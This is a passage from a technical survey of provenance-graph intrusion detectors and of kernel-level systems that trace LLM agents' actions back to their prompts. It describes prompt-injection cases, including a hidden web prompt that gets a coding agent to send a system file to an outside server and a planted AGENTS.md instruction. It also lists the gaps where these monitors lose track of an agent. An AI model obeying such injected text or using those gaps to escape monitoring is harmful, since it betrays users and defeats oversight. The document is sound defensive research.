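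Another way to shrink the graph is to merge repeated events. For example, if a process writes to the same file at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, one edge can replace all three without losing any paths, provided that between the writes the process received no new data and no process read the file. But if the process read a password file at 1.5 seconds and a second process read the output at 2.5 seconds, the write at 2 seconds is the only link between the password file and the second process. A reducer that preserves dependencies must therefore keep that write. Merging also removes the record of how often an event occurred, which some detectors need.

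### Five ways to use the graph

BackTracker needs an alarm from somewhere else. Later systems use the graph to raise alarms or to decide which ones deserve attention:

| System | Takes in | Learns | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLMES | The graph and written rules for stages of an attack | Which rule matches are routine | Connected stages with a high combined score |
| NoDoze | Another detector's alarms, with the events around them | How often each event occurs | The alarms with the rarest histories |
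| UNICORN | The growing graph of a whole machine | Typical summaries of the graph and how they change | A period that does not fit |
| KAIROS | A stream of edges | To predict each edge's type | Groups of suspicious time windows |
| ORTHRUS | A stream of edges | To predict each edge's type | Individual nodes |

HOLMES looks for several stages of an attack connected by a path in the graph. One rule might match when a process receives data from an untrusted address, another when that process starts a shell, and a third when the shell sends a sensitive file to another machine. Each match has a severity, and HOLMES combines the severities of the connected stages into one score. A status page that makes PHP-FPM start a shell would match only the rules for the early stages, so it would score lower than a complete attack.

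This approach can miss attacks that do not follow the expected path. Sun and colleagues cite a comparison in which HOLMES found 74 to 98 per cent of malicious nodes in DARPA's test data but only 23 per cent in a company's data. HOLMES did worse on the company's data mainly because it traces attacks from untrusted external addresses, and some malicious processes there never contacted one directly.

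**NoDoze** ranks alarms by how rare the surrounding events are. Suppose 90 per cent of the programs PHP-FPM starts are shells. Of those shells, 80 per cent read disk-usage.sh and 0.1 per cent contact an unfamiliar server. The path for the status page has a frequency of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the path for the attack has a frequency of 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. NoDoze subtracts these from 1 to get anomaly scores of 0.28 and 0.9991, so it puts the attack at the top of the analyst's list even though the same rule raised both alarms. Longer paths have smaller products even when every step is ordinary, so NoDoze also corrects for length.

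NoDoze cannot find an attack that the original detector missed. It scores events by how often they occur across an organisation, so an attack that spreads to many machines before anyone notices could make its own events look common.

**UNICORN** summarises the whole graph. It labels each node by its surroundings, for example as a shell that was started by a web server and then wrote a file. It counts the labels, giving older events less weight, and compresses the counts into a fixed-size summary. During training, it groups similar summaries into states and learns which states normally follow each other. It raises an alarm when a new summary fits no state or arrives in an unfamiliar order. The alarm shows roughly when something unusual happened, but the analyst may have to search thousands of nodes to find it. UNICORN may also miss a small attack that barely changes the counts.

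**KAIROS and ORTHRUS** use graph neural networks, which represent each node as a list of numbers and update that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. The numbers come to reflect both the node and the activity around it. The network then uses them to predict the type of each edge, such as read, write or execute. It trains only on harmless activity, so a poor prediction suggests that the event is unusual.

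An edge's score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the edge's correct type. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to PHP-FPM starting sh, but only 0.001 to sh writing to disk-usage.sh. The two edges score 0.11 and 6.9. KAIROS adds up such evidence over time windows and links windows that share suspicious nodes. ORTHRUS instead gives each node the highest score among its edges, so sh and disk-usage.sh both score 6.9. It flags nodes that score higher than any node in a separate set of harmless data, then divides the flagged nodes into two clusters and reports the higher-scoring one. It then searches the graph around the reported nodes to reconstruct the attack, as Bilot and Pasquier (2025) explain in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*.

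Other detectors make predictions about nodes. Flash predicts whether each node is a process, file or connection, and MAGIC hides information about some nodes and learns to reconstruct it. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that node-based and edge-based detectors make different mistakes. Node-based detectors tend to flag things that are new but harmless, such as a file with a new path after a software update. On one Linux data set, MAGIC and another detector, NodLink, each produced more than 90,000 false positives. Edge-based detectors can miss a compromised process whose individual actions are common.

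### How the threshold produces false alarms

The highest score in a set of harmless data seems a cautious threshold, but how cautious it is depends on the size of that set. Suppose *N* harmless nodes set the threshold and the detector later scores another harmless node of the same kind. Each of the *N* + 1 nodes is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the threshold with probability 1 ÷ (*N* + 1). Among *M* new harmless nodes, the expected number of false positives is

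*M* ÷ (*N* + 1).

With 350,000 new nodes, this formula gives 3.5 false positives if 100,000 nodes set the threshold, but about 350 if only 1,000 did. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) derives the formula and shows the effect on one trained model, where using smaller samples of the same day's harmless data raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464. The formula also assumes that harmless behaviour does not change, so new software can cause many more false positives.

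ORTHRUS's clustering step has a different weakness. It always puts some flagged nodes in the higher-scoring cluster, even on a day without an attack.

### The DARPA data and their labels

Most papers on these detectors use data from DARPA's Transparent Computing programme. In a series of exercises, several research teams recorded machines while testers carried out attacks among simulated everyday activity. The third exercise, E3, dates from 2018. Its data sets are named after the teams' collectors, and only some come from Linux. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, examined four of them:

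| Data set | Operating system | Recorded events | Events that a graph of processes, files and connections leaves out | Processes with a command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | FreeBSD | 41 million | 12% | 99.8% |
| FiveDirections | Windows | 261 million | 34% | 3% |
| TRACE | Linux | 813 million | 59% | 100% |
| THEIA | Linux | 106 million | 58% | 99.6% |

Even the command lines in CADETS provide little information. Nearly 225,000 processes share only 130 distinct command lines, and simple commands such as sleep and top dominate. FiveDirections has gaps of up to 8.5 days. THEIA has the most complete and varied details, but changes to its simulated workload altered what counted as normal. TRACE divides processes into units of work, as BEEP does, which may partly explain why so many of its nodes carry little information.

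DARPA's reports describe the attacks only in general terms, so researchers have to decide which nodes were malicious. Bilot and Pasquier describe three broad methods for labelling malicious activity. One labels everything within two edges of a known malicious node, another labels every event in a batch that contains an attack, and the third labels everything descended from the attack's starting point. These methods can label thousands of nodes as malicious. When the ORTHRUS researchers compared DARPA's reports with the logs by hand, they found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per data set.

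The choice of labels can decide whether a detector appears to work. On CADETS, Moon and colleagues scored the same MAGIC alarms against two sets of labels. The labels from ThreaTrace, an earlier detector, mark 12,852 nodes as malicious and gave a precision of 94.4 per cent. The ORTHRUS labels mark 46 nodes and gave a precision below 0.1 per cent.

ThreaTrace's result also depends on how its developers counted successes. It raised 994 alarms on CADETS, and only seven were for nodes that its own labels mark as malicious, a precision of 0.7 per cent. But its scoring method counts a malicious node as detected if there is an alarm within two edges of it, and ignores false alarms within two edges of a malicious node. This produced 12,847 detections, almost 13 times the number of alarms, and 843 false alarms, for a precision of 93.8 per cent.

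### Whether simple models match complex ones

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight detectors in one framework to compare them with the same data, labels and tuning. They also built Velox, a detector without a graph neural network. It converts the names of the nodes at the two ends of an edge into numbers, then uses a small neural network to predict the edge's type. Velox had the best detection results on five of seven DARPA data sets and was faster and lighter than the other detectors.

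Their main measure was attack detection precision (ADP). An analyst may need only one good alarm to discover an attack, so ADP counts an attack as found when the detector flags any of its nodes. Suppose there are two attacks. The detector's highest-scoring node belongs to the first, the next eight are harmless, and the tenth belongs to the second. At the first node, precision is 1 and the detector has found half of the attacks. At the tenth, precision is 0.2 and it has found both. ADP is the area under this curve:

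0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Velox and ORTHRUS both had an ADP close to 1 on CADETS, but Bilot and colleagues had selected the best models for this comparison. Moon and colleagues trained each detector 40 times on two of the data sets and averaged the results. They also examined the effect of a step in the shared framework that saves several versions of a model during training and reports the one with the best ADP on the test data. An operator could not choose a version this way, because it requires knowing where the attacks are.

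| Data set and detector | ADP, best saved version on test data | ADP, final version |
|---|---|---|
| CADETS, ORTHRUS | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| THEIA, ORTHRUS | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.76 | 0.42 |

Each detector won on one data set. Changing the method of selection cut the scores by roughly half but did not change the winners. With the final versions, an analyst working down the list on CADETS would have to examine about 1,200 nodes on average to find at least one from every attack, with either detector. On THEIA, the averages were about 440 nodes for Velox and 15,400 for ORTHRUS.

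Moon and colleagues also found a fault in Velox's code. Velox is supposed to use only fixed details such as names. But if a node was both a source and a destination of edges in a batch, the code multiplied the node's numbers by 1 + 1/*d*, where *d* is how often the node received an edge. This gave Velox some information about the shape of the graph. The results above come from a corrected version. They show that a simple model can still compete, but they do not support the claim that names alone explained the original results.

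Guerra and colleagues tested an even simpler detector, an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear during training. They compared it with ORTHRUS, Velox, MAGIC and Theseus, a more complex model of their own that combines a graph neural network with a transformer. They trained each model five times, chose thresholds using only harmless validation data, and held out the last part of each data set for testing. They labeled a process malicious if it lay on a path from the attack's origin to its final effects.

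The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision *P* with the true-positive rate *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are:

| Data set | Allowlist | ORTHRUS | Velox | MAGIC | Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TRACE | 0.107 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| THEIA | 0.273 | 0 | 0.097 | 0 | 0.251 |

The allowlist came first on all four datasets, but on CADETS and FiveDirections only because every detector did badly. On CADETS, 88 per cent of Velox's alarms were correct on average, but it found fewer than 1 in 200 malicious processes. Those alarms could be enough to alert an analyst, who would then have to find the rest of the attack without Velox.

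AUROC does not reveal this weakness. MAGIC's AUROC on TRACE was 0.997, so a randomly chosen malicious process almost always scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmless processes were so much more common that many of them still scored higher than malicious ones, and at the chosen threshold MAGIC detected almost none of the malicious processes.

The results on THEIA are the best evidence for a complex model. Theseus had a precision of 61 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the allowlist, and a false-positive rate about one twenty-fourth as high. Lowering its threshold to 60 per cent of the original value raised its F1 score to 0.62, well above the allowlist's. Nobody could have known in advance that this threshold would work best, but the result shows that Theseus had learned more than which names were new. The allowlist would also miss an attacker who used only programs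 already on the machine.

Yang and colleagues also report that a more complex detector performed better. Their detector, ProvFusion, scores each node by its details, its position in the graph and its interactions, then combines the scores by voting. On six DARPA data sets it averaged 24.8 true positives and 6.2 false positives, while the next-best detector averaged 7.2 true positives and 136.5 false positives. ProvFusion found 13 of 14 attacks, only one more than its closest competitor, so most of the improvement was in raising more true alarms and fewer false ones. The team that built ProvFusion also refined the attack labels, and nobody has yet tested it under Guerra's protocol.

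Simple models match complex ones on most of the DARPA data. The result on THEIA suggests that this is partly because the data contain little for the complex models to learn from.

### Outside the benchmark

Xiao and colleagues tested five detectors on data from two commercial security services, one with about 5,000 Windows users and the other with about 10,000 Linux users. They kept each detector's published settings and repeated every test ten times. Activity in this data was much less predictable than in DARPA's exercises. In the E3 data, over 96 per cent of processes had unfamiliar behaviour in less than a fifth of their log entries. On one real machine, this was true of about 65 per cent of processes, and about a fifth of processes had unfamiliar behaviour in every entry.

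They first tested whether a detector trained on one machine would work on another. On a Windows test machine, the five detectors had an average AUROC of 0.87 when trained on that machine, 0.60 when trained on a real user's Windows machine, and 0.49, no better than guessing, when trained on a Linux machine. In the opposite direction, training on Windows data raised the average on the Linux machine from 0.51 to 0.64, perhaps because the Windows data were more varied. Even then, most of the detectors flagged harmless nodes about as often as malicious ones.

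The researchers then used two real attacks. In the first, intruders broke into more than 2,000 cloud servers through a database with a weak password and used them to mine cryptocurrency. The detectors trained on four days of one server's logs and were tested on the day the attack began:

| Detector | Malicious cases found | Harmless cases flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 39% | 51% | 0.39 |
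| Flash | 0.3% | 4% | 0.54 |
| ORTHRUS | 0.03% | 0.004% | 0.64 |
| KAIROS | 2% | 52% | 0.56 |
| NodLink | 86% | 19% | 0.92 |

NodLink did best because it examines the text of command lines, and the attackers' encoded commands looked very different from normal ones. It still produced almost 40,000 false positives, though many were repeated runs of the same programs, and they came from only 321 distinct programs or other entities. Its true positives, about 27,000, came from 112 entities. ORTHRUS raised only 18 alarms, nine of them correct. An analyst could easily have checked them all and discovered the attack, but the alarms covered almost none of it.

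The second attack stole information from a Windows machine. The intruder was already there when logging began, so the detectors learned from data that included the attack. NodLink had an AUROC of 0.94, and the other four detectors scored between 0.42 and 0.54. Xiao and colleagues had found such attacks by writing rules and checking the alarms by hand, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that written rules would miss. Catching those attacks is the main reason to use anomaly detection.

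On another machine, where users' activities changed every day and there was no attack, three of the detectors flagged more than 23 per cent of harmless cases. KAIROS flagged under 12 per cent and ORTHRUS under 1 per cent. Some false positives were new activities, such as downloading many images during an online meeting. Others were rare activities that had appeared in training, or familiar ones with new file names or addresses. The researchers reduced NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25 to 10 per cent by grouping similar processes and dismissing groups that occurred often. An analyst who checked one process per group would have about a third as many cases to examine.

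Accuracy also depended on how the researchers defined a node. MAGIC's AUROC on the Windows test machine ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 depending on whether they identified processes only by name and connections only by address, or also used process IDs and port numbers. Computing time was a smaller obstacle. Flash, the fastest detector, took 34 seconds to train on a graph with about a million nodes and edges.

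### Language models as investigators

A language model can use knowledge that a detector trained on one machine lacks. When Xiao and colleagues gave an LLM the encoded commands from the mining attack, it decoded them, recognised a known mining script and extracted the address of the attackers' server. This was a single example, and someone had already selected the relevant commands.

SHIELD, the system by Sun and colleagues in which an LLM investigates suspicious periods in a log, makes that selection automatically. It starts with the most suspicious events and adds others connected to them, an idea similar to BackTracker's, but it doesn't build a provenance graph of the whole log. It also gives the LLM a profile of what the programs involved normally do. The LLM then identifies the malicious events and entities, names the attacker's tactics and writes an account of the attack. By contrast,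 a detector that flags only sshd, the remote login program that runs on almost every server, leaves the analyst to work out why it is suspicious.

On the DARPA E3 data, SHIELD had an average precision of 98 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for ORTHRUS and less than 1 per cent for Flash and MAGIC. Sun and colleagues labelled the data the same way ORTHRUS did, so generous labels do not explain the difference. However, DARPA's descriptions of these attacks had been public for years, and an LLM may have learned about them during training. SHIELD's precision was lowest on simulated attacks from the NodLink project, but NodLink itself reached only 9 per cent there. Of the four LLMs Sun and colleagues tried, DeepSeek-R1 did best overall.

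## Linking kernel events to an LLM agent's instructions

Suppose a user asks an LLM agent to reorganise some code, and the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to add a back door. The agent's own log may show that it successfully ran a script, and the kernel's log may show that a shell wrote to a file. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *AgentSight* to explain why neither log is enough, since each could contain the same entries if the agent had done what the user wanted. An investigator has to work out which kernel events came from which instruction, but the two logs seldom share an identifier linking them.

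### What each log leaves out

The kernel's log doesn't contain the user's request, and the application-layer log may not show what a script did after it started. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a shell command in the application-layer log doesn't prove that the command ran.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 114 recorded violations of projects' rules to test systems that enforce such rules on coding agents. A third of the violations were direct tool calls, a third happened inside scripts, and a third were hidden behind commands that looked harmless. Three systems that examined only tool calls detected between 34 and 40 per cent of the violations, and handled almost none of the hidden ones correctly. ActPlane, which checks kernel events, detected 77 per cent. The gap would be smaller for an agent that rarely ran scripts.

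User IDs seldom help link kernel events to an agent's instructions. According to eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* documentation, an agent that AgentSight records still runs as the normal user. Its events therefore have the same user ID as those of the developer's editor and shell, and the same login ID if they all started from one login. Running the agent under a separate account would distinguish it from the developer, but wouldn't distinguish between its tasks. Even process IDs can be too coarse, because an agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent that runs in the same process.

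### Containers, process trees and labels

The simplest solution is to run each session in its own container. King and colleagues did this for the recorded sessions in ACE, their collection of agent activity. Each container had its own copy of strace, which traced the session's first process and all its descendants and wrote to a log inside that container. Each log therefore covered a single session and excluded processes outside its container.

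To check this, they ran three sessions at once in each of ten trials, giving each session a unique tag. None of the 8,240 recorded events contained another session's tag. The check could detect a misplaced event only if it included a tag, and it did not look for missing events, but the design gives little reason to expect one session's events in another's log.

King and colleagues exclude agents started directly on a shared machine without a wrapper, agents already running when collection began, and agents built into code editors or other desktop programs. Many developers use agents in one of these ways. Also, a container identifies only the session, which may include dozens of instructions.

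If the agent does not run in a container, a collector can follow its process tree. The collector starts with the agent's process ID, adds the ID of each new child of a tracked process, and removes IDs when their processes end. This covers the shells, compilers and scripts that the agent starts, but not work that it passes to a program that was already running, such as a database or a scheduler. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, acknowledge the same gap in their system, Argus. If several agents run as separate processes and communicate through sockets or shared files, each copy of Argus observes only its own agent's tree.

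A collector can label the agent's process and copy that label to whatever the process may have influenced. In ActPlane, for example, a process that reads a file of passwords acquires the file's label. If the process then writes a second file, that file gets the label too, and so does any program that reads it. A label shows only that information from its source may have reached the labeled file or process.

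### Matching model replies to kernel events

AgentSight combines the process tree and the text of the agent's conversation with its model. That conversation normally travels over an encrypted connection, so AgentSight reads it inside the agent's process. The agent passes each request as plain text to a function in its encryption library, usually SSL_write, and receives the decrypted reply from another, SSL_read. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to both functions to copy the text, then reassembles replies that arrive in pieces.

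Other eBPF programs record when processes start, open files or make connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendants. A program in user space then adds context, such as the path for each file descriptor, and links events to model replies using three signals:

- **Lineage:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event follows a reply within a short window, between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
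- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model tells the agent to run `pytest tests/test_login.py`, and these events follow:

| Time after the reply | Event | In a 500 ms window? | Shares text with the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | The agent's shell starts pytest on that file | Yes | Yes |
| 300 ms | A formatter from an earlier request rewrites login.py | Yes | No |
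| 6 s | pytest writes a results file | No | No |

All three processes descend from the agent. The start of pytest is easy to link to this reply. The results file also came from this reply, but it can be linked only through its descent from the pytest process. The formatter falls within the window, although an earlier reply caused it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues do not explain how AgentSight links events when the signals conflict, or report how often its links are correct.

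AgentSight finally gives the linked events to a second LLM, which is told to analyse them as a security expert would. In the main case study, the user told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt got it to send a system file to an outside server by presenting the transfer as a build step. AgentSight captured the sequence from the page to the transfer and merged 521 events into 37. The second LLM reported an attack with high confidence because the transfer did not fit the agent's stated goal.

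Two other cases involved faults instead of attacks. A research agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments, and the second LLM identified the loop. In a team of six coding agents, AgentSight showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked. These examples show what the combined record can reveal, but the evaluation did not include a set of harmless sessions for counting false alarms.

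Wong and Chen warn that matching log entries by time alone can attribute one agent's action to another when several agents work at once. Their system, ExecWeave, can look for a process with a matching program name or arguments for up to three seconds after a tool call. It links the two only if exactly one process fits, and labels the link as inferred. In constructed tests with several suitable processes, ExecWeave made no link, while a version that chose the process nearest in time made false links.

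ExecWeave linked the wrong process when the right one was missing from the log and a similar one was present. Its portable collector is likely to miss short-lived processes because it takes periodic snapshots of the running processes. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, in all 30 trials it missed a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds. With one every 20 milliseconds, it found the process in 18 of 30 trials. Collectors that use kernel hooks do not have gaps between snapshots, but a lost record could still lead to a link to the wrong process.

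### Labels that pass through files

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, track an agent's influence without reading its prompts. Agent-Warden labels the agent's process and then applies four rules:

| Event | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| A labelled process starts a child or loads a new program | The child inherits the label, and a process that loads a new program keeps it |
| A labelled process writes to a file | The file gets the label |
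| An unlabelled process reads a labelled file | The process gets the label |
| A labelled child process ends | Its parent gets the label |

Agent-Warden waits until an operation has succeeded before it applies a rule, so a refused write doesn't label a file. It stores a file's label with the inode, and renaming the file doesn't remove the label. Each time a label spreads, Agent-Warden sends a record to user space, where another program builds a graph.

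The last rule covers short-lived helper processes. An agent may start one that does some work and ends within milliseconds, and the rule keeps the parent process connected to that work. Because the parent may never have used the child's results, Cui and colleagues describe the connection as a deliberate overestimate.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script that the agent had not started then read the file. Langfuse, which records agents at the application layer, recorded the agent's own activity but not the later read. Agent-Warden used the file to link that read to the agent's activity. It also linked a read that a background service made tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended.

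Cui and colleagues repeated the test 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden on each of two machines. All 120 runs produced the expected graph. This shows that the rules work consistently in the one scenario tested, but the runs did not measure how many unrelated processes would acquire labels during ordinary work.

### A label for each new prompt

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with AgentSight's method of reading model traffic. It searches the decrypted text for words that mark a request to a model. When it finds a new, independent prompt, it creates a numeric chain ID and attaches it to the thread that sent the prompt.

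The chain ID then passes to child processes, to files that a labelled process writes, and to processes that later open or execute those files. It also passes from sender to receiver through sockets. Each record AgentLoupe sends to user space contains its chain ID, so the program there can group events without comparing times or file names.

AgentLoupe gives a process a file's label when the process opens the file, whereas Agent-Warden does so only after a successful read. A process that opened a file but never read it would therefore get the label only under AgentLoupe.

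When an agent receives a new prompt, a new chain ID replaces its old one, and AgentLoupe records a link between the two IDs. This keeps all of an agent's activity in a long session from merging into one group. An older label cannot replace a newer one, and a label from one session cannot replace the label on a process in another. AgentLoupe rejects these transfers but still records them as links.

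One of the two case studies depends on such a link. In one session, an agent added an instruction to AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for project guidance. The instruction was for later agents to run a certain command when they received an ordinary request. An agent in a separate session read the file and ran the command, a harmless stand-in for an attack. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through AGENTS.md, and an LLM that examined the combined record reported the planted instruction and the unauthorised command.

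### A job that runs an hour later

The other case study concerns cron, the Linux program that runs jobs at set times. Suppose an agent leaves behind a script that contacts an outside machine:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A model reply tells the agent to write sync.sh and schedule it |
| 10:00:01 | The agent's shell writes sync.sh |
| 10:00:02 | The same shell adds the job to cron's schedule |
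| 10:05:00 | The agent exits |
| 11:00:00 | cron starts a new shell, which reads sync.sh |
| 11:00:01 | The new shell connects to 203.0.113.10 |

Cron started at boot, so the new shell does not descend from the agent. AgentSight could link the 10:00 reply to both writes, but its filter would discard the events at 11:00. Removing the filter would not be enough, because an hour is far outside the time window. A container that lasted only as long as the session would not help either, because a job scheduled inside it would disappear with the container, and a job scheduled on the host would run outside the trace.

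An investigator with a complete kernel log could search backwards from the connection, as BackTracker does. The search would go from the new shell to sync.sh, then to the shell that wrote it, and would stop at the agent's process, which may have handled many requests that morning.

Under Agent-Warden's rules, sync.sh would get a label at 10:00 and pass it to the new shell at 11:00. But Agent-Warden does not record network connections or prompts, so the investigator would need other logs to find out where the shell connected and what the user had asked for.

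AgentLoupe followed the whole path when Bao and colleagues tested it on a job of this kind. The chain ID passed from the agent to the script, then to the process that cron started and to its connection. The 165 log entries covered five interactions with the model, all in one chain. The chain ID therefore narrowed the search to those five, but an investigator would still have to read them to find the one that produced the script.

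| Method | Links the writing of sync.sh | Links its later run | Links the connection | Traces the job back to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own log | If the agent logged the command | No | No | The request |
| Container for one session | Yes | No | No | The session |
| AgentSight | Yes | No | No | The model's reply |
| Backward search of a complete kernel log | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent's process |
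| Agent-Warden | Yes | Yes | No | The agent's process |
| AgentLoupe | Yes | Yes | Yes | A chain of model interactions |

The AgentLoupe row comes from a test of a scheduled job, and the other rows are inferred from how each method works. Bao and colleagues likewise argued from AgentSight's design that it would fail, and left a direct comparison for future work.

### Labels that spread too far

The main weakness of labels is that they can spread to unrelated processes, as cron also shows. Cron has to read its schedule, so it would acquire the agent's label from the entry the agent added at 10:00:02. Under Agent-Warden's rules, every job cron started afterwards would inherit the label, including a nightly backup unrelated to the agent. AgentLoupe replaces a process's label when the process sends a new prompt, but cron never sends one. An administrator would have to make labels expire or exclude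 certain files from labelling, and an expiry time of less than an hour would break the true link to sync.sh.

Agent-Warden's rule for processes that end can have a similar effect. A child that outlives its parent often gets systemd, the service manager, as its new parent. Cui and colleagues warn that when the child ends, the label may pass to systemd, and everything systemd started later would inherit it.

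Labels also accumulate in the agent's process, causing the same dependence explosion as in other long-running processes. In Argus, a command that reads a password file acquires a label, which passes to the agent when the command's output returns through a pipe. Every command the agent starts for the rest of the session then gets the label too. Kashyap and colleagues chose this rule because the model might copy the password into a later command. The kernel cannot detect whether it did.

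ActPlane never removes labels by default, for the same reason. Its developers suggest starting a subprocess without the inherited labels when too many have accumulated. AgentLoupe creates a new label for each prompt, which is closer to BEEP's division of a process into units of work. However, an agent's conversation history carries text from one prompt to the next, so a command under the new label may still depend on a file that the agent read under the old one. An investigator has to follow the links that AgentLoupe records between chains to find this dependency, and following all of them could lead back to the whole session.

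### Links that labels miss

Agent-Warden does not pass labels through pipes, sockets or memory-mapped files, so a program that receives data through a pipe gets no label from the transfer. It also does not cover io_uring. It keeps file labels in memory with the kernel's copy of the inode. A restart erases them, and a shortage of memory can too, even though the file remains on disk. A job scheduled for next month could easily lose its label before it runs.

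No local method can follow what happens on another machine. Wong and Chen note that if an agent uses a remote tool, the local log can show the request and the connection but not what the tool did.

The systems that read prompts also depend on finding the right encryption functions. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js include their own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to locate the functions inside each program. It cannot do this for the code editor Cursor, so it reads Cursor's session files instead and again relies on an application-layer log. Programs in Go or Rust may use encryption code that lacks these functions. For such agents, Argus takes the user's request from the command line or terminal, but it cannot read the conversation with the model.

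Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe attaches a label wrongly or misses a true link. Doing so would require sessions in which the cause of every event is independently known. AgentSight and Agent-Warden have not been tested this way either, so the evidence for all three systems comes from a few scenarios that their developers designed.

### The privacy cost of reading prompts

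Encryption normally keeps an agent's conversation with its model out of the kernel's log. AgentSight and AgentLoupe capture that conversation in readable form on the monitored machine, so their records can be more sensitive than an ordinary audit log. A prompt may include private source code, customer data or a password that the agent found in a file. eunomia-bpf advises users to treat AgentSight's logs and databases as sensitive because they can contain prompts, replies, file paths and web request headers. By default, AgentSight saves a recording in the directory where the user started it.

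Using a second LLM to analyze the data can expose it again. If that model runs on another company's servers, the investigator sends that company the prompts along with the system events.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends removing sensitive content from such records, limiting how long organisations keep them, or storing only a summary of how the events are connected. ExecWeave's connections to agent frameworks record only metadata by default. These measures make later investigation harder. AgentSight matches the file names and commands in a reply with system calls, so an operator would have to remove sensitive text after the matching. Investigators could then no longer check a link against the original reply.

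## Cost and noise when the monitored program is an LLM agent

A collector that links kernel events to an agent's instructions has to run for the whole session and do more with each event than one that only writes a log. Even so, developers report slowdowns of 0.2 to 8.4 per cent, whereas auditd made the file benchmark postmark take eight times as long. Reading the log may take more work than collecting it, because a session of a few seconds can produce thousands of events, and often only a few of them help an investigator.

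### Measured slowdowns

The figures below are increases in elapsed time, from the start of a task to its end:

| Collector | Task | Time without it | Increase | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Exploring a repository | 128.0 s | 3.4% | 3 |
| AgentSight | Writing a script | 22.5 s | 4.9% | 3 |
| AgentSight | Compiling a repository | 92.4 s | 0.4% | 3 |
| AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | Exploring a repository | 167.1 s | 4.5% | 5 |
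| The same | Writing a script | 100.4 s | 2.5% | 5 |
| The same | Compiling a program | 23.0 s | 1.7% | 5 |
| AgentLoupe | Exploring a repository | 167.1 s | 4.5% | 5 |
| AgentLoupe | Writing a script | 100.4 s | 8.0% | 5 |
| AgentLoupe | Compiling a program | 23.0 s | 7.7% | 5 |
| Agent-Warden, x86-64 | 1,000 cycles of process and file operations | 1.57 s | 0.2%, 1.1% | 90 |
| Agent-Warden, ARM64 | The same | 8.30 s | 3.5% | 90 |
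| ActPlane, 32 rules | Replaying 68 tool actions | Not stated | 1.9% | 3 |
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Compiling the Linux kernel | Not stated | 6.5% | 3 |

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and measured an average increase of 2.9 per cent across the three tasks. Bao and colleagues set similar tasks on a four-core machine and got the same average for AgentSight, although the figures for individual tasks differ.

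Most of AgentLoupe's slowdown comes from its labels. With labels turned off, it added only 1.7, 3.1 and −0.1 per cent to the tasks' running times. Labels added 1.8 seconds to compilation and nearly 5 seconds to each of the other tasks, but they slowed compilation by the largest percentage because it took only 23 seconds. Bao and colleagues write that compilation keeps the overhead of labels to a minimum, which is true in seconds but not as a percentage.

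The other two tests did not use a live model. Cui and colleagues ran a script that repeatedly creates processes and reads, writes and renames files. The two x86-64 figures are for the two versions of Agent-Warden, which store their labels differently. For ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded tool actions with rules loaded but none firing. With 100 rules instead of 32, the increase stayed below 8.4 per cent.

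A live agent makes small overheads hard to measure because it may do a task differently each time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran one coding task three times without changing anything, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The standard deviation is about 32 per cent of the mean. With that much variation, the standard error of the difference between two averages of *n* runs is about

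0.32 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

of the mean, or 26 per cent for three runs. Reducing it to 1.5 per cent, so that a 3 per cent overhead would stand out, would take about 900 runs with the collector and 900 without. The tasks in the table probably vary less than this one, but neither the AgentSight nor the AgentLoupe evaluation reports the spread. AgentLoupe's −0.1 per cent must be partly chance, because a collector cannot speed up compilation. The two evaluations are reasonable evidence that overhead is small, but not that one task costs a percentage point more than another.

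### Why the slowdowns are small

An agent often waits for its model, and the collector has little to record during that time. The AgentCgroup study measured 144 tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of software engineering problems. It used Claude Code with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 through a cloud service and GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor. The average task took 5.8 minutes with Haiku and 10.8 with GLM, divided as follows:

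| Activity | Share of task time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 40–45% |
| Starting the container and the agent | 31–48% |
| Running tools | 13–24% |

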